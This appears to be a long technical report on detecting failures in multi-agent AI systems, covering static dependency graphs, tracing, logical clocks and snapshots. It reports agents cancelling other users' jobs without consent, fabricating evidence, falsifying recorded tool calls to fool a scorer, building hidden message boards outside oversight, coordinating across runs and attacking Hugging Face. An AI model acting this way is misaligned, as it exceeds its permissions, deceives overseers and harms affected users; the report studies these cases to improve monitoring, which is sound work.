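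Two of the researchers said that their jobs could wait. Cancelling those jobs would leave enough for all 40 of the most urgent jobs and five of the ten that the remaining researcher wanted. But somebody has to decide to cancel them, and agents did so less often in larger teams. In Sonnet 5 teams of four, 66% of the agents took some action during the night, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share dropped from 82% to 25%. The whole group can lose the night's work when agents leave their users' jobs running, even though no agent has done anything obviously wrong.

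Some agents did step in, but without asking. GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. The software let any agent cancel any job. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a monitor that looked only at the group's score would favour conduct that the affected users would probably resent. (Another model judged whether the agents had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against those of people.)

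Adding a team lead with no jobs of its own improved the score at every team size. When Paliskara and colleagues told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight outscored the coordinator. The comparison somewhat favors the teams, because the researchers warned the lead against dividing the budget equally but only asked the coordinator to do its best for everyone.

#### A lead without a list

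In the merge queue, four users each want a software fix merged before a release, but there isn't enough time to test them all. The coordinator merged the more valuable of two fixes first 97–100% of the time, while the teams did so 19–49% of the time.

In the scenario with the least testing capacity, adding an unguided lead lowered the team's score from 65% to 38% for Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% for Sonnet 5. Without a lead, Opus 5 agents scored 97% when they were told the release manager's order of priority. Sonnet 5 agents also had to be told to drop the last fix, and then scored 95%. The 97% and 95% results come from only about five runs each, but the contrast with the unguided lead suggests that the teams needed an agreed order of priority more than they needed a lead.

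#### Facts that arrived but went unused

At the clinic, every appointment is taken, so an agent must move a routine patient to make room for an urgent one. In half the scenarios, the facts that make a case urgent arrive over several calls, which may reach different agents. For 80% of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed in these scenarios, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. For 57%, the agent handling the patient had them all when it last acted but still did not make a suitable booking. Opus 5 agents often chose a later day to avoid moving another patient.

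Letting agents message one another did not help either. Across all the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 teams succeeded 69.5% of the time with messaging and 81.0% without it. The teams without messaging could still exchange information through shared patient notes and a shared calendar.

Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to send an urgent patient elsewhere, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. With these clearer instructions, success rose sharply, to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both rates were well above those of their coordinators, but the coordinators never received the instructions.

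#### Dinner ordered before the message arrives

The last environment involves group orders and bookings. In one scenario, four colleagues share a $92 dinner budget. One of them, Darius, has coeliac disease and has asked for two cheap gluten-free sides so that the others can eat properly. An order that follows his request costs $91.90.

Messages reached an agent only at its next turn, so the agent placing an order often did so before seeing the relevant request. Across all the scenarios, someone had sent that agent the request in 94–99% of completed team orders, but the agent had it in view in only 47–67%. Orders honoured the request 56–68% of the time when the agent had it in view and 19–36% when it did not. An interaction graph drawn from sent messages would show a link even when the information had not arrived in time.

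This delay can cause a failure among agents that work correctly, but some agents also behaved badly. In 65–77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that contradicted the request, such as removing an item the user had asked for. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, an agent made an unsupported claim about somebody, according to another model that judged the transcripts. The experiments don't show whether either behaviour lowered the scores.

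To test remedies, Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had failed. When the agents tried again with no other change, they honoured the request in 45.5% of Opus 5 runs and 30.3% of Sonnet 5 runs. Letting only a lead place the order did not improve these rates. A software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages raised them to 73.1% and 62.3%. The failures were therefore partly due to timing, which the platform could fix without changing the agents.

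### Whether stronger models remove these failures

These problems may disappear as models improve. Mythos 5 agents made peace far more often than Opus 4.6 agents, newer models merged more of their code, and groups running on more capable models pooled scattered facts better in the hidden-profile tests. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem successfully shared one repository and database, and they ran on a newer model than any in the experiments above. But they also had a single goal and a lead, which agents in a shared workspace usually don't.

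The clinic results are harder to reconcile with this view. They allow a comparison of five models on scenarios where the facts arrived over several calls:

| Model | Coordinator | Team | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.6% | 56.9% | 35.7 |
| Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% | 14.4 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3% | 67.9% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70.2% | 44.9% | 25.3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% | 14.8 |

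GPT-5.6-sol, the model that did best alone, lost the most in a team. Its loss shrank to 4 points when each patient gave all the facts in one call, so its agents could do the work but handled divided information poorly. Five models with different reasoning settings can't establish a trend, but a model's ability at the task is a poor guide to how well its agents will share it. Better instructions also helped more than a better model did. Across all the clinic scenarios, Sonnet 5 teams with the better instructions succeeded 91.8% of the time, compared with 70.5% for Opus 5 teams without them.

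Greater capability can also make a conflict worse before it eases. Anthropic found that the Mythos models often succeeded in locking out other agents before they settled, and concluded that neither greater intelligence nor the alignment of individual agents leads naturally to coordination. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues similarly argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that individually aligned agents can produce unsafe outcomes when they share finite resources, so designers should work on the rules that govern the group.

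Better models will probably reduce the failures that come from poor judgement, such as mistaking an agent with different instructions for a saboteur. They are less likely to prevent failures that come from how the system is set up. An agent can't honour a request that has not reached it, and a profit-maximising seller has more reason to match its rivals' prices if it understands the market well. The remedies that worked required somebody to control the shared resource or to write instructions for every agent. When the agents have different owners, usually only the operator of the platform where they meet can do either.

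## Why a static dependency graph cannot detect these failures

When agents choose their own links, a static dependency graph can't show whether a particular run is failing. Engineers often study such a graph before a system runs, and it can reveal many faults in a group of agents, including some that testing would miss.

### Three graphs drawn before the run

Large websites consist of many small programs, called microservices, that call one another over a network. Their operators keep a map of services, with an arrow from each service to the ones it calls. The map is most useful for judging how much depends on a single service. *Complexity at Scale* (Winchester, Xu and colleagues, 2025) maps two weeks of calls at the Chinese company Alibaba and identifies one service that 13,030 others called. An engineer can tell from that number, before anything breaks, that an outage there would be serious.

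The declared graph of a workflow is also static. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that extracts this graph from four common agent frameworks and checks every path through it. In the paper's example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Urgent emails still go out, so a test that used only urgent emails would pass. The program finds the dead end without running any agents and prints the path that leads to it.

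The same program checks rules about order, such as a rule that a person must review an email after an agent drafts it. In one workflow, the static check found a path that broke this rule and that none of ten random simulated runs took. Xavier and colleagues wrote the 18 test workflows themselves and included typical defects on purpose, so their results don't show how common such defects are.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, collected 783 bugs in declared workflows from reports about 13 frameworks. Only about a quarter were visible in the dependency graph's arrows. The others depended on how the steps behave. For instance, if two agents write to the same shared variable at the same time, one result overwrites the other unless the designer has specified how to merge them. The researchers' program, APSIS, therefore adds such details to the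 graph. On 135 buggy workflows and their corrected versions, it found 84% of the bugs, and 91% of its warnings were correct. The researchers excluded any bug that left no trace in the graph, so the 84% covers only bugs that a static check could find in principle.

A third kind of graph comes from the agents' code. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that reads the code and draws a graph of agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and approval rules. Suppose a research agent can search the web and hand its task to a second agent, which can send email if a person approves. The graph shows a path from the user's prompt through both agents to the email tool, including the approval step. It also links two agents if one writes to a memory that the other reads, even if they never exchange messages.

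AgentFlow analysed 5,399 agent programs and found 238 in which text from a prompt could reach a sensitive tool, such as one that runs commands or sends data out. The researchers checked 100 of its reports and confirmed 73. In most of the other 27, the path was real but the tool was fairly harmless. They also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow had not reported, and found nine risks. AgentFlow had missed some of these because the program attached tools or organised its agents in an unusual way while running.

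Wang and colleagues explain that their graph includes everything the code permits and cannot predict what will happen in any single run. In the example, it does not show whether the research agent will hand over the task or the second agent will send an email. They also left out finished products such as Claude Code, so their results provide little evidence about the systems whose structure varies most from run to run.

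### Searching 6,549 projects for endless loops

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, much the same team (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for one of the failures that matter here, loops in which agents could keep calling models, tools or one another without limit. Their program, IAL-Scan, draws a graph from the code and finds its cycles. It keeps the cycles that repeat something costly or keep adding to the agent's memory, then checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. For example, a ten-turn limit on a conversation does not stop an outer loop that keeps starting new conversations.

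IAL-Scan found 340 suspicious cycles in 6,549 projects. A language model discarded most of them as harmless, leaving 74 reported findings. Manual inspection confirmed 68 of these (91.9%), in 47 projects. The other six were also real loops, but each had a limit that IAL-Scan had failed to detect. Fourteen of the 68 confirmed findings were conversations between agents with no limit on the number of turns. Without the language model's filtering, 272 of the 340 warnings would have been false. The search also missed at least seven loops that other methods found.

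This is useful because a developer can add a limit before anyone runs the program, but a confirmed finding means only that the code allows an endless loop. One of the 68 was in an assistant published by NVIDIA. When its model returns an empty answer, the program adds a request for "a real output" to the conversation and tries again, with no limit. If the second attempt succeeds, the run ends normally. The code is the same whether the assistant tries twice or two thousand times, so a graph drawn from the code can't show how many attempts a run makes.

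Hou and colleagues also exclude loops whose lack of progress can't be inferred from the code. The "polite loops" described earlier, in which agents keep rewording a rejected proposal, are probably among them, at least when the number of turns is limited.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case against relying on a static graph has three premises:

1. Whether a run fails depends on which links occur, in what order and with what content.
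2. The agents choose these things during the run.
3. A graph fixed before the run stays the same whatever the agents choose.

A detector that uses only the static dependency graph must give the same verdict on every run, because the graph contains no information about which run is taking place. If some runs fail and others don't, the detector will be wrong about some of them, however well it analyzes the graph.

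The failures in earlier sections support the first premise. The agent that never contacted the colleague who held the material it needed failed because a link was missing. The agents that ordered dinner before reading a colleague's request failed because of the sequence of events. The groups that chose the worse job candidate communicated plenty, but their discussions left out the decisive facts or gave them too little weight. The second premise holds to different degrees in different systems. In a fixed workflow, agents still choose what their messages say but have little or no choice of links. The third premise is true by definition.

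A static graph could also include probabilities, for example that the tester contacts the coder in 30% of runs. These might show that about 5% of runs will deadlock, which would help someone decide whether to use the system. They would not identify which runs will deadlock. A detector that reported every run as sound would be right about 95% of the time and would never catch a deadlock.

### Five agents and 84 possible cycles

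Whoever draws the graph must decide how to treat links that the agents may or may not form. Suppose a lead gives tasks to four helpers, and all five share an open channel.

If the engineer draws only the lead's assignments, the graph has four arrows and no cycle. Two helpers may later start waiting for each other, but the graph does not include those dependencies, so a program that checks it for cycles will not detect the problem.

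If the engineer instead draws every link the channel permits, there are 5 × 4 = 20 arrows. Each may or may not occur in a run, so the number of possible sets of links is

2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

The graph also contains many cycles. A cycle of k agents requires choosing the k agents and then one of the (k − 1)! orders in which they can form a circle:

| Agents in the cycle | Ways to choose them | Orders for each choice | Cycles |
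|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 5 | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| Total | | | 84 |

A warning triggered by any cycle in this graph is on before the agents start and stays on whether or not they finish. Listing the cycles separately doesn't help either, because all 84 are possible in every run. With ten agents, the list would have 1,112,073 entries.

An engineer can include only the likely links in the graph. This reduces false warnings, but the monitoring software then misses any failure that involves an omitted link. Agents that organise themselves are more likely than a fixed workflow to form links that nobody expected.

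### Two runs with the same links

Two runs can have the same links even though only one fails. Suppose agent A has locked a database schema and agent B is using the only test server. A tells B that it needs the server to test its changes, then waits.

In the first run, B replies at 9:10 that the server is free. A runs its test, releases the schema and finishes.

In the second run, B also writes back at ten past nine, but says it can't release the server until it has the schema. A won't release the schema until it has tested its changes, so both agents wait forever.

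Both runs have the links {A → B, B → A}, so a static graph that contains both arrows fits the sound run as well as the deadlock. The times are also the same, so even the two runs' interaction graphs would be identical. A detector would need information about the content of the messages, or about which agent was waiting for what. A graph drawn during the run is therefore necessary for detecting many of these failures, but not always sufficient.

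### When a static graph can rule out a deadlock

The strongest objection to this argument is that a static graph can sometimes prove a failure impossible, which is better than detecting it. If the graph includes every way one agent could wait for another and has no cycle, no run can contain a circular wait, because such a wait would have to follow the graph's arrows in a cycle. The proof covers every possible run, including those that no test would try.

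A designer can arrange this for the five agents by numbering them and letting each send requests only to higher-numbered agents. Replies can still travel in either direction, because an agent does not have to wait after sending one. The same method works for agents created during the run if each new agent gets a higher number than any existing one. Plain subagents in Claude Code already have this kind of structure.

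However, the graph has to include everything an agent might wait for, including locks and queues. If agents 1 and 2 can each lock a file that the other needs, they can deadlock even though only agent 1 may send requests to agent 2. When the graph comes from program code, it is hard to be sure that nothing is missing, as the nine risks that AgentFlow overlooked suggest.

A proof that the graph has no cycles rules out only the failure that the engineer thought to check for, and many others remain possible. A false claim can still spread along a chain, which has no cycles. The service agents that together exceeded a $40 spending cap didn't have to wait for one another.

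A dependency graph drawn from code usually has one node for each agent the programmer defined, however many copies exist during a run. An agent that can delegate to a copy of itself therefore appears as a single node with an arrow back to itself. A static check can warn that delegation might never end, but the graph doesn't show how many copies a run creates.

### What it costs to restrict the agents

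Designers could also make the second premise false by preventing agents from choosing their links. AWS's *Multi-agent orchestration*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends much of this. It advises developers to appoint a central arbiter for conflicts, assign tasks by fixed rules based on a list of what each agent can do, and decide in advance which agent takes over if another fails. It describes direct coordination between agents as the least mature approach, in which "conflicts produce deadlocks, circular dependencies, or inconsistent state". The guidance gives no measurements and recommends Amazon's own products, but the deadlocks in earlier sections show that the danger is real.

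Chen and colleagues give a similar reason for using fixed workflows. An agent that is free to organise the work may loop, skip a required step or act before checking that it should. A fixed graph makes the order of steps predictable. The 783 bugs they collected show that fixed workflows can also fail badly, but a developer has a chance of finding those bugs in advance.

If each of the five agents may send requests only to higher-numbered agents, 10 of the 20 possible links remain, which allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of the 1,048,576 possible sets of links. However, 29,281 of the possible sets contain no cycle and so could not cause a circular wait. The fixed order forbids more than 96% of these. It also forbids many sets with cycles that would have done no harm, for example when A asks B a question in the morning and B asks A a different one in the afternoon.

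The practical loss is smaller than these numbers suggest, because agents can often do the same work another way. Suppose the tester has a higher number than the coder and finds a file missing. It can't ask the coder for the file and wait, but it can return the task with an explanation, and the coder can send a new request with the file attached. This takes longer, and the tester may have to repeat some of its work.

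The evidence on how much restriction hurts performance is mixed. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, centralised teams solved nearly as many tasks as decentralised ones, so putting an orchestrator in charge seemed to reduce performance very little, though the reduction may be greater in a team of a hundred. The workflow generated at runtime did much better than the fixed one on GAIA, but it probably used a different model. Restriction probably makes sense when the designer knows the parts of the task in advance, as in processing refunds, but it is harder to justify for finding an unfamiliar bug.

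Software could also restrict agents only when necessary, letting any agent send a request to any other unless the request would complete a circle of waiting agents. That would allow all 29,281 sets of requests without a cycle, as well as those in which earlier waits end before later ones begin. But the software would have to monitor the run to know which agents are waiting at each moment. Similarly, Xavier and colleagues warn that their guarantees may lapse if a framework adds agents or changes the links during a run, unless the program checks the graph again, which takes about a tenth of a second for 5,000 nodes. A check that runs again after every change is no longer purely static, and it still shows only what the new graph permits.

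AWS advises combining restrictions with monitoring. At the more advanced levels of its guidance, the arbiter steps in only when there is a conflict instead of handling every message. AWS also advises developers to record the arbiter's decisions and deliberately cause failures to test whether the replacements work.

### Microservices also change at runtime

A further objection is that ordinary microservices also change while they run, and engineers manage them anyway. In *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture*, Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan (2023) studied 22 months of the company's records. Services appeared and disappeared daily, and 18,500 were active on the last day. Of the 180,000 new services that appeared during the period, almost 90% were gone by the end. Most of the turnover came from a platform that gives each machine-learning model it hosts its own service name. Among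 ordinary services, 40% existed throughout.

Alibaba's services changed less from day to day, but the calls between them varied widely. In two weeks, Winchester and colleagues counted 79.7 million distinct sets of calls triggered by requests. A map of all the calls in those two weeks was often a poor guide to the calls in a particular minute. The service with the 26th most callers on the map ranked 4,809th by average number of callers in a single minute, because different services called it at different times.

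Microservices still have more predictable dependencies than agents. Winchester and colleagues point out that these dependencies are fixed in the code, and a user's request determines only which of them are used. Huye and colleagues found that, depending on the type of request, 72–82% of callers used one particular set of services more than half the time. A monitor can learn these patterns and flag a call that doesn't fit. An agent, by contrast, can message another agent it has never contacted before, for a reason that appears nowhere in its code.

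Meta's services also used only about 0.1% of the links that could exist between them (393,622 of 342 million). Agents on an open channel are allowed to use every possible link, but they may not use them all, so the two cases are not fully comparable. Agents with clear roles may settle on a few regular partners, and a monitor could then learn their habits too. Testing this would require measuring which links agents use in large groups over many runs.

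Engineers who maintain microservices don't rely on a static dependency graph alone to detect outages. They also trace requests through the system and measure how the services perform. Huye and colleagues advise that tools using such a graph need a way to detect when it is out of date, and Winchester and colleagues recommend combining the static view with a view of the running system. The comparison with microservices supports the argument about agents, and it shows that the problem is not new, although agents make it worse by choosing both their links and the content of their messages.

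Even a perfect record of calls would miss dependencies between services that share a machine but never call each other. A typical machine at Alibaba hosted about 15 services, and a fault in one can spread to the others, for instance when it uses up the memory. The Claude agents that had to stop because their shared machine ran out of capacity depended on one another in the same way.

### Deciding in advance and watching the run

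The argument against static graphs applies only when some possible runs fail and others don't. A static check may be able to prove that every possible run is sound, as with the numbered agents, or that every run that reaches a certain point must fail. Chen and colleagues describe a workflow in which one agent analysed a question and another verified the answer. The verifier always returned the work to the analyst, and the designer had provided no way out of the loop. One run cost $47,000 before anyone noticed; with a proper limit, it should have cost less than $50. A static check could have found the mistake before the first run. Once the agents were running, only information from the run could have shown the owner that they had reached the loop and were spending money.

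Static analysis can therefore rule out some failures in advance and show that others are bound to happen, but it cannot detect a failure as it occurs. Programmers have long used both static and runtime analysis. According to *GRADE* (2026), a paper on recording agents' dependencies, graphs of the dependencies in a program's text date from 1987, and by 1990 researchers had developed graphs of the steps a program actually executed. *Agents as Software* (2026) proposes a similar combination for agents. A static analysis would flag any path on which an agent could take a serious action before it has the required evidence, and a monitor would check each step of the run against everything recorded so far.

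A static check and a runtime monitor can use the same rule. Xavier and colleagues turn "after drafting an email, get a human review before drafting another" into a small machine with three states. Before the run, their program follows every path through the workflow, tracks the machine's state, and reports any path that reaches a second draft without a review. During the run, a monitor updates the same machine after each event. If an agent drafts a second email without a review, the machine enters its violation state, and the monitor can warn someone or stop the run.

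Unlike the static version, the monitor doesn't need the paths in advance, so it also works for agents that choose their own links. It needs only the events, but from every agent involved, since one agent may write the first draft and another the second.

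## What must be recorded to see the structure as it forms

When agents choose which other agents to work with, a monitor must record what each agent did and what prompted it. Ordinary program logs often omit the cause. A log may show that a testing agent started work at 10:05 but not that a coding agent had asked it to.

### An identifier for every handoff

Developers use identifiers so that anyone reading a trace can work back from an action to the original request. The software assigns an identifier to each run when the first request arrives, to each message, and to each activation, which is one stretch of work by one agent. Activations need their own identifiers because the same agent may be activated many times in a run. When an agent hands something over, its software attaches the run and message identifiers, and the receiver's software copies both into the record of the new activation.

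Suppose a planner asks a coder to fix a login page, the coder asks a tester to check the fix, and the tester asks the planner which browsers matter. Each waits for an answer, so the three are deadlocked. A complete trace contains the whole cycle:

| Message | From | To | Run | Prompted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | Planner | Coder | R1 | The user's request |
| m2 | Coder | Tester | R1 | m1 |
| m3 | Tester | Planner | R1 | m2 |

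Suppose the coder starts the tester with a script that doesn't pass the identifiers on. The tester's software finds no run identifier, so it creates a new one, R2. Run R1 now contains only the link from planner to coder, and R2 only the link from tester to planner. Neither run has a cycle, so a monitor that searches each run for circular waits will find none.

Merging the two runs by agent name gives a chain from tester to planner to coder, but the link from coder to tester that would close the cycle is still missing. If several copies of the planner are running, merging by name could also mix up their work.

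An agent's activation can have more than one cause, as when a writer agent starts only after two research agents have reported. Common tracing formats give each record a single parent, so the trace links the writer to only one of the research agents unless a developer adds a link to the other.

### Which event came first

Sorting records by time is unreliable because the clocks on the agents' machines may not be synchronized. If the tester's clock is two minutes slow, a message that the coder sent at 10:05 may be recorded as arriving at 10:03, before it was sent.

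In 1978 Leslie Lamport defined an order that needs no clocks. Event a "happened before" event b in any of these cases:

- The same agent did both, and did a first.
- a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt.
- a happened before some third event, which happened before b.

If neither event happened before the other, they are concurrent. Neither can have influenced the other, even if accurate clocks show them an hour apart.

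Lamport also showed how to number events so that the numbers follow this order. Each agent's software keeps a counter, raises it by one at every event and attaches it to every message. On receiving a message, it sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own value and the message's. If the coder sends a message numbered 8 and the tester's counter is at 3, the receipt is number 9. The numbers therefore rise along a chain of influence, but a higher number doesn't prove influence, since the planner may also have an event numbered 9 that has nothing to do with the coder's message.

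A vector clock removes this ambiguity by attaching to each message a list with one counter for each agent. The list is long in a team of 1,000, and it has to grow whenever an agent joins. A monitor can instead work out the order afterwards from the message identifiers, if none are missing.

The same method works for shared files if the software numbers each version and records who reads it, because version 7 must have been written before anyone could read it. Without such records, a false belief can spread with no visible path. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes a case from the AI Village in mid-2025. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list. Agents that came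 across the file took it as proof that the list existed, and four of them searched for the list for four days, although people kept telling them it didn't exist.

A message trace would contain o3's request but not the later reads of the file. Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence, which would have shown that a colleague had created this one empty. They warn that no single measure would have been a clean fix.

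### A picture of the whole group

A monitor may also need to record the state of every agent at one moment, which is difficult if it can't read them all at once. Suppose a coder has a budget of 60 tokens and a tester has 40, and the coder transfers 20 to the tester. If the monitor reads the coder's budget before the transfer and the tester's after it, it counts 60 + 60 = 120 tokens, though only 100 exist.

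A snapshot is consistent if it records the sending of every message that it records as received. The one above is inconsistent because it shows the tester with tokens that the coder has not sent. A snapshot in which the coder has sent the tokens but the tester has not received them is consistent. In that case, the monitor finds 40 + 40 = 80 tokens and must count the other 20 as in transit.

K. Mani Chandy and Lamport published a method for taking such snapshots in 1985:

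1. One agent's software records its own state, then sends a special marker on every outgoing channel before it sends anything else.
2. When another agent's software first receives a marker, it records its own state, notes that channel as empty and sends markers on all its outgoing channels.
3. On each of its other incoming channels, it records the messages that arrive after it recorded its state but before that channel's marker. These were in transit.

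The snapshot is complete when every agent has received a marker on every incoming channel. If the tester starts a snapshot just after the coder has sent the 20 tokens, the tester and the coder each record 40. The 20 tokens then reach the tester before the coder's marker does, so the tester's software counts them as in transit, and the total is 100.

Messages in transit also matter when a monitor looks for deadlocks. Suppose it notes at 10:00 that the coder is waiting for the tester. The tester sends its answer at 10:01, then asks the coder a question and waits. If the monitor reads the tester's state at 10:02 and ignores messages in transit, it will report a deadlock that doesn't exist. A full snapshot would include the answer on its way to the coder. A real deadlock lasts until someone intervenes, so one that appears in a consistent snapshot will still be there when the snapshot is complete.

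The method requires messages to arrive in the order sent, with none lost. Each agent's software must also know all of that agent's channels, which is hard when agents choose their own links. If each of 1,000 agents could message every other, the method would need 999,000 markers, one for each direction between each pair. A team that keeps its tasks in one database has an easier option, because a single read can return a consistent list of who has claimed what. That list leaves out anything an agent has read but not yet acted on.

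### What each step relied on

An event may or may not have influenced the events that came after it. *GRADE* gives the example of an agent that reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. If the price changes after the agent reads it but before it confirms the reservation, the confirmation is invalid, although all three steps ran in the right order. To find the fault, an observer has to know that the confirmation relied on the price the agent read.

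Yue Zhao's paper therefore draws two sets of links between the same steps. Execution links show which step followed which and who handed work to whom. Dependency links show which earlier results a step used. Zhao grades each dependency link by the evidence for it. A link is "observed" if the trace shows the access, for instance when two steps edit the same file. It is "declared" if developers added logging to capture it, and "inferred" if it rests on an assumption.

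The simplest assumption is that every step used all the earlier ones. A run of n steps then has n(n − 1)/2 dependency links. A 29-step run would have 406 links whatever the agent did, so we can learn only the length of the run from them.

#### Do dependency links help to predict failure?

Zhao tested observed links on 3,114 runs from six collections of database, coding and web tasks. A simple statistical model first used each run's size (its numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents) to predict whether it had failed. Zhao then added four features of the dependency links to the model, such as the length of the longest chain and the largest share of a run that relied on one step. As a control, Zhao rewired the links so that each step relied on the same number of earlier steps as before, but on different ones.

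Each score below is the chance that the model rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Collection | Run size only | With observed links | With rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench (database) | 0.619 | 0.665 | 0.654 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 0.628 | 0.713 | 0.710 |
| SWE-Gym (coding) | 0.663 | 0.804 | 0.811 |
| OpenHands (coding) | 0.698 | 0.695 | 0.693 |
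| tau2-bench (database) | 0.722 | 0.706 | 0.713 |
| AgentRewardBench (web) | 0.765 | 0.756 | 0.761 |

Observed links improved the predictions in three collections, but rewired links did about as well. Zhao had predicted that the observed links would do better, but no collection showed a clear difference between the two after correction for multiple tests. The improvements therefore can't be attributed to knowing which step relied on which.

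Two of the three improvements are also fragile. The SWE-Gym improvement disappeared when the model could use run length more flexibly. The 600 SWE-agent runs come from only 35 tasks, and that improvement disappeared when Zhao kept runs of the same task from appearing in both the training and test data.

#### Simple features and graph neural networks

Zhao also tried three graph neural networks, which learn from the whole graph instead of a few chosen features. Within a collection, they did about as well as the simple model with run size and dependency features, averaging 0.70–0.71 against 0.72. The simple model was better at predicting failures in a collection not used for training. It averaged 0.639 with a low of 0.553, while two of the networks had lows of 0.337 and 0.234.

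A plausible reason is that the networks relied on run length, which can mislead in an unfamiliar collection. A model that used only run size scored 0.359 on SWE-Gym after training on the other five collections, so it tended to rate successful runs as riskier. But Zhao didn't tune the networks, and they differed from the simple model in several ways, so the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

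The simple model's advantage may not extend to new kinds of task either. When Zhao trained it without any coding runs, its score on SWE-Gym fell from 0.590 to 0.343, below the 0.379 it averaged with rewired links.

These results are limited evidence about groups of agents. The number of agents never varied within a collection, and an observed link shows only that two steps touched the same thing, not that one relied on the other. Zhao also examined a multi-agent collection, Who&When, but its traces don't show what each step read, so the dependency links had to be inferred and gave no information beyond the order of the steps. Anyone who claims to predict failures from the shape of a graph should first check how well run length alone predicts them.

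### What current tools record

*Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, from the open-source monitoring project OpenTelemetry, defines a common trace format that developers can use. It has one kind of record for creating an agent and another for invoking one. An invocation record has fields for the agent, the conversation, the model, any error and the number of tokens used. Only the type of operation and the model's provider are always required. Software should include the agent and conversation identifiers when they are available, and message text is optional. As of April 2026 the conventions still had the status "Development", so they may change.

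Without the optional text, an observer can see that the coder invoked the tester but not what the coder asked. That is enough to find a loop of invocations, but not to distinguish the sound run from the deadlock in the earlier test-server example, where only the content of one reply differed. Still, messages can contain private data, which is a good reason to leave the text out. Zhao warns of the same risk in logs of what agents read and write, and recommends collecting as little as possible and restricting access.

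OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* also includes conventions for the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol in 2025 for communication between agents. It gives identifiers to messages, tasks and groups of related tasks, so agents from different companies can agree on which task a message belongs to. But if the receiving agent passes the work to a third agent under a new identifier, the first company loses track of it, just as the monitor lost track of the tester.

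Reid and colleagues ask for more than these formats require. They count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, including a shared file system. They advise organisations to log each agent's actions, handoffs, changes of state, intermediate outputs and relevant context. Each running copy of an agent should have its own identifier, because otherwise nobody can tell which of 30 identical agents made a change.

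Reid and colleagues also recommend logging what an agent inferred from a message. In their example, an assistant asks a booking agent for flights to Sydney without naming the departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. The message contains nothing false, so the error shows only in the inference. Logging inferences would be useful but not fully reliable. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what it acts on.

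The guidance is a framework and has no measurements of how well these logs work. Few of the companies consulted for it deliberately connected their agents as of mid-2026, but agents working for different employees could interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Invocation records would miss these interactions.

### Contact through channels nobody planned

Agents can also communicate through channels that their developers never meant them to use. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, agents that were supposed to work separately turned an internal service into a message board, and some went on to attack Hugging Face. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that copies of Claude Mythos 5 had coordinated through public websites across separate runs of its own tests.

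OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine part of its incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. The declared graph of these agents had no links, so a trace of approved contacts would have been empty.

A missing link in a trace can therefore mean that two agents had no contact or that nobody was recording the channel they used. The permitted graph can also be incomplete, because engineers can list only the channels they know about. Engineers can make a trace more complete by keeping records at the shared services and network gateways as well as in the agents' own software. For the 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a log at their single gateway would cover all outside contact, as long as no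 agent bypassed the gateway.

Engineers can also test for unknown channels by giving one agent a random number that it has no reason to share, then searching the other agents' work for it. If the number turns up where no recorded link could have carried it, the trace is missing a channel. Not finding the number is much weaker evidence that the trace is complete, since agents may use an unrecorded channel without passing the number along.

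Even a recorded contact is of little use if nobody recognises it. A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know that the board existed or what it meant. Their staff then rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the messages. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board.

The agents also interfered with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, some recorded tool calls differed from the commands that had run. The changes they saw were small, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The investigators also had to reconstruct when events took place. Both problems are reasons to keep a second record that the agents can't alter.

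OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluation. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well on incidents that look different.

### How much the group influenced its members

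It is still unclear how much of each agent's behaviour the other agents caused. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it thought an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. Other agents read the board and refused to take part, and some acted to stop a transfer of private data.

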